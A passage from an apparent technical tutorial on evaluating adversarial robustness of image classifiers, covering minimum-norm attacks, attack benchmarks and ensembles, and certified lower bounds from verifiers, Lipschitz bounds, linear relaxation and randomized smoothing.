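Many robustness tests use fixed-ε attacks instead. The best-known one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens it whenever its norm exceeds ε. PGD looks for the most confident error within the ball of radius ε, so its perturbations tend to be about as long as ε allows. The attack either succeeds or fails on each image at that ε, so a robustness curve needs a new run for every point.

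A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image, because the distances it finds give the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. These distances are upper bounds on the true distances to the decision boundary, so the estimated curve never lies below the true one.

A search over ε can also turn a fixed-ε attack into a minimum-norm attack. Suppose PGD fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255. The next run uses 3/255, and each later run halves the remaining interval. The smallest ε at which PGD succeeds is an upper bound on the distance. Failure at a smaller ε does not establish a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded there.

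### A penalty with an adjustable weight

Szegedy and colleagues picked a target class and minimized

c‖e‖ + loss(x + e),

where the loss is small if the network confidently predicts the target class. They ran the minimization for several values of the weight c to find a short perturbation that reached the target. With a convex loss, this method would give the exact distance to the target class. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so it gives only an approximation.

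Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried seven different penalties. The most effective one uses the scores directly. In the ℓ2 version, the attack minimizes

‖e‖₂² + c · max(0, highest other score − target score).

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the penalty is zero once the target class has the highest score, so from then on the algorithm only shortens the perturbation. The cross-entropy loss in the older method never reaches zero and keeps falling as confidence in the target class rises.

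The search fails if the weight c is too small. Suppose the input is a single number, and changing it by e leaves the target's score 4 − 2e below the highest score, so the boundary is at e = 2. For e below 2, the objective is e² + c(4 − 2e), which has its minimum at e = c if c is less than 2. With c = 1, the search therefore stops halfway to the boundary. If c is 2 or more, the minimum is exactly at the boundary.

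A very large c does no harm in theory, but in practice gradient descent with a large c first lowers the penalty and does little to reduce the distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These percentages measure only the loss from an imperfect choice of c, since the true distances were unknown.

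The attack gives the distance to one target class. The boundary distance is the smallest of these distances over all target classes, so a full search runs the attack separately for each one, with a new binary search over c each time.

### A norm ball that shrinks and grows

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack from 2019, avoids the weight c. It moves the perturbation towards the boundary within a ball of radius ε, then shrinks the ball after a success and enlarges it after a failure. DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm, because it rescales the perturbation to length ε at every step. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms with an attack called FMN, which shortens the perturbation only if it is longer than ε.

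Let m be the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so that m is positive until the class changes. FMN starts with e = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute m and its gradient g at x + e.
2. If no perturbation so far has changed the class, set ε to ‖e‖ + m/‖g‖*, which is the current size plus the linearised distance still to go.
3. If the current perturbation does not change the class but an earlier one did, increase ε to (1 + γ)ε.
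4. If the current perturbation changes the class, store it if it is the shortest so far. Then reduce ε to (1 − γ)ε, or to the length of the shortest stored perturbation if that is smaller.
5. Move e by a distance α in the direction that lowers m fastest, project it onto the ball of radius ε, and clip the pixels to the permitted range.
6. Reduce γ and α.

After a fixed number of rounds, FMN returns the shortest stored perturbation.

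As an example, take a one-dimensional input with m = 3 − 2e − e², which is zero at e = 1. At e = 0, m is 3 and its slope is −2, so the first ε is 1.5. If α is large enough for every step to reach the edge of the ball, and γ takes the values 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, the search proceeds as follows:

| ε | m at e = ε | Class changed | Next ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.25 | yes | 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05 |
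| 1.05 | −0.20 | yes | 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 |
| 0.945 | 0.22 | no | 0.945 × 1.08 = 1.021 |
| 1.021 | −0.08 | yes | 1.021 × 0.95 = 0.970 |
| 0.970 | 0.12 | no | 0.970 × 1.04 = 1.008 |
| 1.008 | −0.03 | yes | |

The shortest perturbation that changes the class has length 1.008, compared with a true distance of 1. Because γ decreases, the radius oscillates around the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts.

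Pintor and colleagues found that FMN often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 queries (runs of the network). On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median ℓ1 distance after 1,000 queries was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for two competing attacks. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the attacks were nearly equal. With ε fixed at 0.15 in ℓ2 on an ImageNet ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%.

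### Projection with a pull back to the input

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) by Croce and Hein resembles DeepFool. At each step, DeepFool projects only the current point onto the linearised boundary, while FAB also projects the original input and moves to a point between the two projections. When the predicted class changes, FAB moves part of the way back to the original input and continues from there.

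On the parabola from the previous section, DeepFool's second step ends at a distance of 1.03 from the original input. Projecting the original input onto the same linear approximation instead gives a closer point, (0.480, 0.228), which is practically on the boundary at a distance of 1.00.

Like DeepFool, FAB computes gradients for all classes. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, FAB took about three times as long per query as FMN, even with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) also follows the boundary, but it starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original input.

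### Search with predicted classes only

Some attacks use only the predicted class, not scores or gradients, so they work even on a classifier behind someone else's web service. One of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input that the classifier assigns to another class, such as random noise. It takes small random steps along the boundary and towards the original input, and keeps a step only if the predicted class still differs from that of the original.

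HopSkipJump replaces some of this random search with an estimate of the gradient direction. It first finds a boundary point by binary search on the line from a misclassified input to the original input. From there it tries many small random perturbations and averages them, after reversing the sign of those that stay in the original class. The average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the other class. HopSkipJump takes a step in this direction and repeats the binary search, which usually ends closer to the original input.

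Both attacks typically need far more queries than gradient-based ones, and they too return only upper bounds.

### When gradients are uninformative

A gradient can be zero or point in a useless direction even when the boundary is close. A gradient-based attack then stops far from the nearest boundary point or finds no class change, so the classifier seems more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

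One reason an attack can fail is the way networks turn scores into probabilities. Scores of 10, 8 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, its decision boundary does not move, but the highest probability becomes so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and an attack that relies on it cannot move. An attack can instead use the gradient of the score difference, which does not vanish. This gradient becomes 100 times larger, but attacks like FMN divide it by its own length, which removes the effect of the scaling. Another solution is to use the difference-of-logits ratio, which for a correct prediction is the score margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example, the ratio is 2/4 before the multiplication and 200/400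 after it.

The attack can also create flat regions. If it raises a pixel to 1.3 and clips the value to 1 before passing it to the network, lowering the pixel slightly doesn't change the network's input. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, and the attack may never lower it again. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimizing w.

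The effect on measured distances can be large. Pintor and colleagues ran several attacks on an undefended MNIST network and on one trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, and chose the best settings of each attack for each image. The median ℓ2 distances after 1,000 queries were:

| Attack | Undefended network | Network with certified training |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| FMN | 1.41 | 0.94 |
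| BB | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| FAB | 1.45 | 2.97 |

The four attacks agree on the undefended network, but their medians differ by a factor of almost four on the network with certified training. A researcher who used only FAB would conclude that certified training doubled the ℓ2 distance, while DDN shows that the median is lower than for the undefended network. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images hindered the early steps of FMN on the certified network. They suggest averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input to reduce the noise.

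### AttackBench

Researchers usually choose their own networks and computational limits when testing a new attack, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations, all with the same computational limit. In the 2024 preprint, this limit was 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and they tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. One of the nine networks was designed to obfuscate gradients.

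Their optimality index compares an attack with the best results of all attacks together. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and they draw a robustness curve from these distances. If A is the classifier's ordinary accuracy, S the area under the curve for one attack up to some ε₀, and S* the area under the curve for the best results, then

optimality = (A · ε₀ − S) / (A · ε₀ − S*).

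An attack has an optimality of 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds with a perturbation of size ε₀ or less. The overall score is the mean over all networks.

In the five-input example from the first section, suppose the best distances for the four correct inputs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, so S* = 0.60. With A = 80% and ε₀ = 1.5, the product A · ε₀ is 1.2. An attack that finds distances of 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 has S = 3.3/5 = 0.66, so its optimality is (1.2 − 0.66)/(1.2 − 0.60) = 90%.

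The leading attacks in the preprint were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, PDPGD uses a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run. APGD is a version of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls. It is a fixed-ε attack, and the benchmark combined it with a search over ε. DeepFool was among the weakest attacks for ℓ2, scoring 41% and 32% in two software libraries.

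The ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values, has no useful gradient. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with the sum of eᵢ²/(eᵢ² + σ), where eᵢ is the change to input value i and σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can gradually remove small changes. The attack also sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values, while FMN needed to change 26.

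The software library can matter more than the algorithm. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the ℓ1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one implementation and 26% in another. According to the preprint, the weaker version restarts the attack five times by default, which uses up the permitted passes before the search reaches small perturbations. For ℓ2 on ImageNet, a version of APGD that used the difference-of-logits ratio loss scored 95.9%, while one that used the cross-entropy loss scored 36.2%.

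The ranking also depends on the computational limit. Most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack take 10,000 steps by default, so a limit of 2,000 passes puts it at a disadvantage. The researchers behind the benchmark include developers of DDN, FMN and σ-zero, but they published their code and results, so others can check the scores. No attack scored 100%, so a combination of attacks would give better estimates than any one alone.

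### Ensembles of attacks

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built such combinations and tested them on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, PDPGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adapts its radius as FMN does. They also ran each attack against the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the attack allows it, from five random starting points. For each image, the smallest perturbation from the whole pool defines what they call the attack frontier.

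Running every attack takes a lot of compute, so they used 17 of the networks to choose a smaller ensemble for each norm. Starting with no attacks, the method repeatedly gives more queries (single forward or backward passes) to whichever attack raises the mean optimality most per additional query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and add more later.

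DDN, the leading ℓ2 attack in AttackBench, received no queries in the ℓ2 ensembles. This is probably because an ensemble benefits most from attacks that succeed on different images, and other attacks in the pool already succeeded on the images where DDN would.

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 remaining networks. AutoAttack combines FAB, two versions of APGD with different losses, and Square, which needs no gradients. It is the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. The table shows the mean optimality of each method and the number of networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

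| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Networks out of 13 (4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 8 / 12 / 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 / 12 / 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 9 / 10 / 10 |

AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version. The ℓ0 ensemble with 12,000 queries had an optimality between 98.1% and 99.8% on these networks.

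AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one ε and no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve of robust accuracy against ε is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could account for part of the small differences in the table.

Robust accuracy at a single ε needs no such interpolation. At the ε values that AutoAttack normally uses, the ensemble with 12,000 queries found robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 networks for ℓ2, and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reported 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%. For ℓ1, the ensemble did at least as well on 10 networks and averaged 0.6 points lower. For ℓ∞, it did at least as well on only 5, and AutoAttack averaged 0.2 points lower. The case for the ensembles is therefore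 strong for ℓ2, but AutoAttack is still slightly better at its usual ε for ℓ∞, the norm robustness research uses most.

AutoAttack also used fewer queries at that one ε. For ℓ∞ it used between 192 and 6,691 per image, depending on the network, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. But a full robustness curve requires running it again at every other ε.

### How rankings of defences change

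Scionis and colleagues had distances for every image, so they could compare the defended networks at any ε. Two CIFAR-10 networks show that comparing at a single ε can be misleading. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together had 58.9%. At larger ε, their curves of robust accuracy against ε cross and the second network is ahead. The area under the second network's curve is slightly larger. For ℓ∞, they found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed beyond the usual ε.

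Varying ε moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking for ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet networks by at least two places for ℓ∞. Some movement is unavoidable, since the ranking at a tiny ε is almost the same as one by ordinary accuracy, while the ranking at a very large ε depends on the few images that are still classified correctly under attack.

To rank networks without choosing an ε, they divide the area under each network's curve by the area for an imaginary best network. For every image, the imaginary network has the largest distance that any real network in the comparison achieved. They call this ratio the Defense Optimality Index. A network's rank depends heavily on the norm, as these five CIFAR-10 networks show:

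| Norm used in training | Rank for ℓ0 | Rank for ℓ1 | Rank for ℓ2 | Rank for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the first four networks ranks first for the norm used in its training. The network trained against three norms does well for two of them but ranks 15th for ℓ∞. Ranks are more consistent across norms on ImageNet, where three networks from one research group, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, are among the top four for every norm.

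### The frontier and the true distance

The attack frontier consists of the best results from a particular pool of attacks, so it is only an upper bound on the true distance. If the true distance at an image is 0.5 and every attack in the pool finds 2.0, each attack has an optimality of 100% at that image. A new attack that finds 0.6 would move the frontier and lower the scores of all the others. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also note that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot give a faithful result for a defence that obfuscates gradients.

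The same limit affects a shortcut they recommend for comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one without further tests. More queries can only lower its curve, so the full test with 12,000 queries would give the same result. The new network's true boundary distances may not be smaller, however, because a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve even further.

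## Exact distances and guaranteed lower bounds

Attacks give only upper bounds on ρ(x), so researchers also look for proven lower bounds, called certified radii. The programs that produce the proofs are called verifiers. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, so it can find ρ(x) to any desired precision. An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some questions undecided, so its certified radius may be far below ρ(x).

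### Why exact distances are hard to compute

A ReLU unit is active if it passes its input on and inactive if it outputs zero. If we knew the state of every unit at the nearest boundary point, we could treat the scores as affine functions of the input, and finding that point would be easy. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units and therefore about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

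Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

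The difficulty arises because ReLU units can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when all three are 0, and otherwise 0. One unit can therefore detect a violation of the condition "a or b or c", and a network can add up the violations of thousands of conditions. Finding an input that brings the total to zero means solving the whole logical puzzle. (Further units can penalize values between 0 and 1.)

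Approximating the distance is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.2. Both results concern the worst case, and the problem can be easier for trained networks.

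### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimizes a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one to compute exact distances. Suppose that a ReLU unit has input z and output y, and that z must lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

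y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU function exactly.

The rest of the network is already linear. The program also requires another class's score to be at least as high as the original class's, and it minimizes the norm of the perturbation e. For ℓ∞, it minimizes t subject to −t ≤ eᵢ ≤ t for every entry of e. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms need no extra binary variables either.

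The one-dimensional classifier from the section on DeepFool, f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1), has two units and four combinations. At x = 0.5, they give:

| Unit with input x | Unit with input x − 1 | Possible inputs | Score | Nearest input with score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 | 1 | none |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 + x | none |
| active | active | x ≥ 1 | 6 − 4x | 1.5, at distance 1.0 |
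| inactive | active | none | | none |

The exact distance is therefore 1.0.

The solver can handle large networks only if it can avoid most of the combinations of unit states. When perturbations are limited to a small ε, many units cannot change state, so they need no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLU units at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The network trained to have provable guarantees had an average of 121 units per image that could change state, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The network trained on adversarial examples had an average of 546, and verification took 136 seconds. The largest network they tested, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images.

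### What exact distances showed about attacks

Carlini and colleagues measured how close an attack comes to the true distance. They used Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, on a small MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons. For each of 10 images and each of the 9 wrong classes, they started from the ℓ∞ distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. They then chose a smaller distance, and Reluplex either proved that no perturbation up to that size reached the target class or returned one that did. They repeated this as a binary search until the interval containing the true distance was 0.001 wide.

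Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the mean distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the exact search. The attack was on average within 12% of the optimum, but in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack had often started in a direction that led to a worse local minimum, and random starting points did not help much. The attack's mean distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the unfinished cases probably include harder ones.

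Exact distances can also confirm that a defence works against every possible attack. In 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both this network and an adversarially trained copy, adversarial training raised the mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, but it reduced the distance in 7 of them.

Attacks with a fixed ε can miss many errors. For one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.2% of the test images. Tjeng and colleagues proved that the true figure was 49.0%, so the network's robust accuracy was 51.0% rather than 60.8%.

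### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A simple guarantee uses the score margin and a limit on how fast the scores can change. Suppose that the vector of all class scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, so that a perturbation e moves this vector by at most L‖e‖₂. Let i be the predicted class. The difference fᵢ − fⱼ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has norm √2, so the difference changes by at most √2·L·‖e‖₂. The class cannot change until one of these differences reaches zero, and the smallest of them at x is the score margin. Therefore

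ρ(x) ≥ score margin / (√2·L).

With a score margin of 2 and L = 4, the certified radius is 0.35.

For a neural network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L, but it is usually much too large. Weng and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The mean certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.00007, while the best attack needed perturbations of 0.148. Some training methods keep L small, which makes the bound more useful.

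Even the smallest valid L must be large enough for the steepest part of the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out that an ideal classifier would have nearly constant scores within each class and sharp transitions between classes. These transitions would make its global Lipschitz constant large, even though most inputs would be far from them.

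They therefore used only the slopes near x. Let Lⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm of ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ in the ball of radius R around x. On the straight line from x to x + e, the difference fᵢ − fⱼ can fall by at most Lⱼ(R)·‖e‖, as long as e stays within the ball. For every R > 0, this gives

ρ(x) ≥ min(R, min over j ≠ i of (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Lⱼ(R)).

A small R excludes distant steep regions but also limits the guarantee to R, so finding the best bound requires trying different values of R. For a linear classifier, the slopes are the same everywhere, and the bound equals the exact distance. Hein and Andriushchenko assumed smooth scores, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended the result to all Lipschitz-continuous scores, including those of ReLU networks.

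In the one-dimensional example at x = 0.5, the score is 1.5 and the steepest slope anywhere is 4. The factor √2 does not apply because there is only one score, so the global bound is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Within 0.5 of the input the slope is at most 1, so R = 0.5 gives min(0.5, 1.5/1) = 0.5. A larger R includes the slope of 4, which lowers the bound to 0.375. The best local bound is therefore 0.5, half the exact distance.

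Local bounds can also be positive where no global Lipschitz constant exists. The parabola classifier's score, x₂ − x₁², becomes arbitrarily steep far from the centre, so the global bound is zero. At the point (1.207, −0.457), the best local ℓ2 bound is 0.53, and the true distance is 1.

The local bound requires the largest slope over a whole ball, which is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Their local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

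### Linear relaxation

Lipschitz bounds use only the steepness of the scores. Linear relaxation instead encloses each ReLU function between two straight lines, and so keeps some information about where the score rises and falls. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, tests a radius ε as follows:

1. Compute the lowest and highest possible inputs, l and u, of each unit in the first layer.
2. If l ≥ 0, replace the unit by the line y = z. If u ≤ 0, replace it by zero.
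3. If l < 0 < u, enclose it between two parallel lines: s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l), where s = u/(u − l).
4. Use these lines to bound the inputs of the next layer, and continue to the output. Wherever a lower bound is needed, take the lower line for a positive weight and the upper line for a negative one.
5. The result is a linear function that never exceeds fᵢ − fⱼ inside the ball. Its minimum there is its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its weights.
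6. If this minimum is positive for every other class j, no perturbation of size ε or less changes the prediction.

Binary search then looks for the largest ε that passes.

In the example at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.9, the input ranges from −0.4 to 1.4. The first unit has s = 1.4/1.8 = 0.778, and its weight is positive, so its lower line is 0.778x. The second unit's input, x − 1, ranges from −1.4 to 0.4, so s = 0.4/1.8 = 0.222. Its weight is −5, so we use its upper line, 0.222(x + 0.4). The lower bound on the score is

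1 + 0.778x − 5 × 0.222(x + 0.4) = 0.556 − 0.333x.

At x = 0.5 this is 0.389, and subtracting 0.9 × 0.333 leaves 0.089. The result is positive, so 0.9 is a certified radius. The test fails at a radius of 0.92.

CROWN, a 2018 successor from some of the same researchers, allows other lower lines. Every line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), and CROWN uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise. In the example, the first unit's lower line becomes x, and the test succeeds for every ε below 1.0. The methods compare as follows:

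| Method | Lower bound at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.375 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic (each unit's range on its own) | 0.7 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.919 |
| CROWN | 1.0 |
| Mixed-integer program (exact) | 1.0 |

Real networks have many more units, and the errors add up from layer to layer. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with exact distances where Reluplex could compute them. The figures are mean ℓ∞ distances to one randomly chosen wrong class for 100 MNIST images:

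| Network | Fast-Lin | Exact | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.031 | not feasible | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.022 | not feasible | 0.148 |

On the two small networks, the certified radius was less than half the true distance, while the attack was within about 20% of it. Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best of several incomplete methods gave ℓ∞ bounds less than half the exact distances. A low certified radius may therefore come from a weak proof method rather than a nearby boundary. Fast-Lin's advantage is that it took only 0.16 seconds per image on the first of the larger networks, while a method that solves linear programs took 21 seconds to certify a radius only about 10% larger.

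### Splitting a problem that relaxation cannot solve

A verifier can make a loose relaxation exact by splitting it into cases. In the example, Fast-Lin fails at ε = 0.95 because its lower bound on the score is negative. The verifier can then consider the two states of the second unit separately. If the unit is inactive, the score is 1 + ReLU(x), which is at least 1. If it is active, x lies between 1 and 1.45, and the score is 6 − 4x, which is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so 0.95 is a certified radius.

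This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case it has to consider every combination of states, but a good relaxation settles many cases after a few splits. Branch and bound can also search for the distance directly. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, observed that binary search with a verifier repeats much of its work for each ε. Their method keeps the shortest class-changing perturbation found so far and discards every case in which the relaxation proves nothing shorter exists. Their solver and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues each did better on some problems.

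### Randomized smoothing

Another way to obtain a guarantee is to change the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned a base classifier into a smoothed one, which predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value.

Suppose that the base classifier returns class A with probability p > ½ on noisy copies of x. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

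σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed prediction. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The bound comes from the base classifier whose probability of class A falls most when x moves by e. This move shifts the noisy copies in the direction of e, so the worst classifier returns other classes beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to e and class A everywhere else. Its probability of A at x + e is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖₂/σ), which stays above ½ until ‖e‖₂ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p gives A at least this probability at x + e.

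This worst case occurs when the base classifier is linear with two classes. An input at distance ρ from the boundary keeps its class with probability p = Φ(ρ/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(ρ/σ)) = ρ. Smoothing does not move a flat boundary, so ρ is the exact distance for both the base and smoothed classifiers. For example, if ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, then p is 78.8% and the certified radius is 0.4.

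In general, the certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the base classifier predicts A everywhere except between 0.60 and 0.61. At x = 0.5, its boundary distance is 0.1. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so p is 99.2% and the certified radius is about 1.2. This radius is correct for the smoothed classifier, but it is about 12 times the base classifier's boundary distance.

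Smoothing needs only predicted classes, so it works for networks much too large for a verifier. However, it has to estimate p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Increasing σ raises this limit but usually makes the base classifier less accurate.

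### Why CLEVER gives no guarantee

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also introduced CLEVER, a score that replaces the largest slope in the local Lipschitz bound with an estimate. To get this estimate, CLEVER samples gradients at random points in the ball around x and applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This is feasible even for large ImageNet networks.

Underestimating the maximum slope makes the supposed lower bound too high. Suppose the ball in the one-dimensional example has radius 1.2 and is centered at 0.5. The slope is −4 only above 1, a region that covers 29% of the ball. There is a 36% chance that three random points all miss this region, in which case the steepest slope among them has magnitude 1. Using 1 as the maximum would give a bound of min(1.2, 1.5/1) = 1.2, although the true distance is 1.0. CLEVER uses many more samples and extrapolates beyond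 them, but in hundreds of dimensions a steep region can occupy a tiny share of the ball.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) raises a related objection. If a network first rounds its input, its scores change only in jumps and have zero gradient almost everywhere. CLEVER then estimates a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust, even if a small change to an input can cause a jump that changes its class.

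*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that an evaluator can compute gradients as if the rounding step were a smooth function. This works if the evaluator knows which step hides the gradients, but it does not remove the sampling problem. Weng and colleagues, some of whom had developed CLEVER, described it as an estimate without certificates. On their two small networks, the mean CLEVER score was 0.043 and 0.039, compared with exact distances of 0.078 and 0.068. The score was therefore below the exact distance on average, but it could still have been above it for individual images.

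### What verifiers can do in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In the 2025 competition, it solved the vast majority of its successful cases within five minutes.

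The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answers independently of the verifiers. If verifiers disagree because of rounding errors, the majority decides. If none of them finds a perturbation that changes the class, the organizers treat the case as robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces VeriStress-GT, a benchmark of networks and inputs whose robustness can be established without relying on the verifiers under test.

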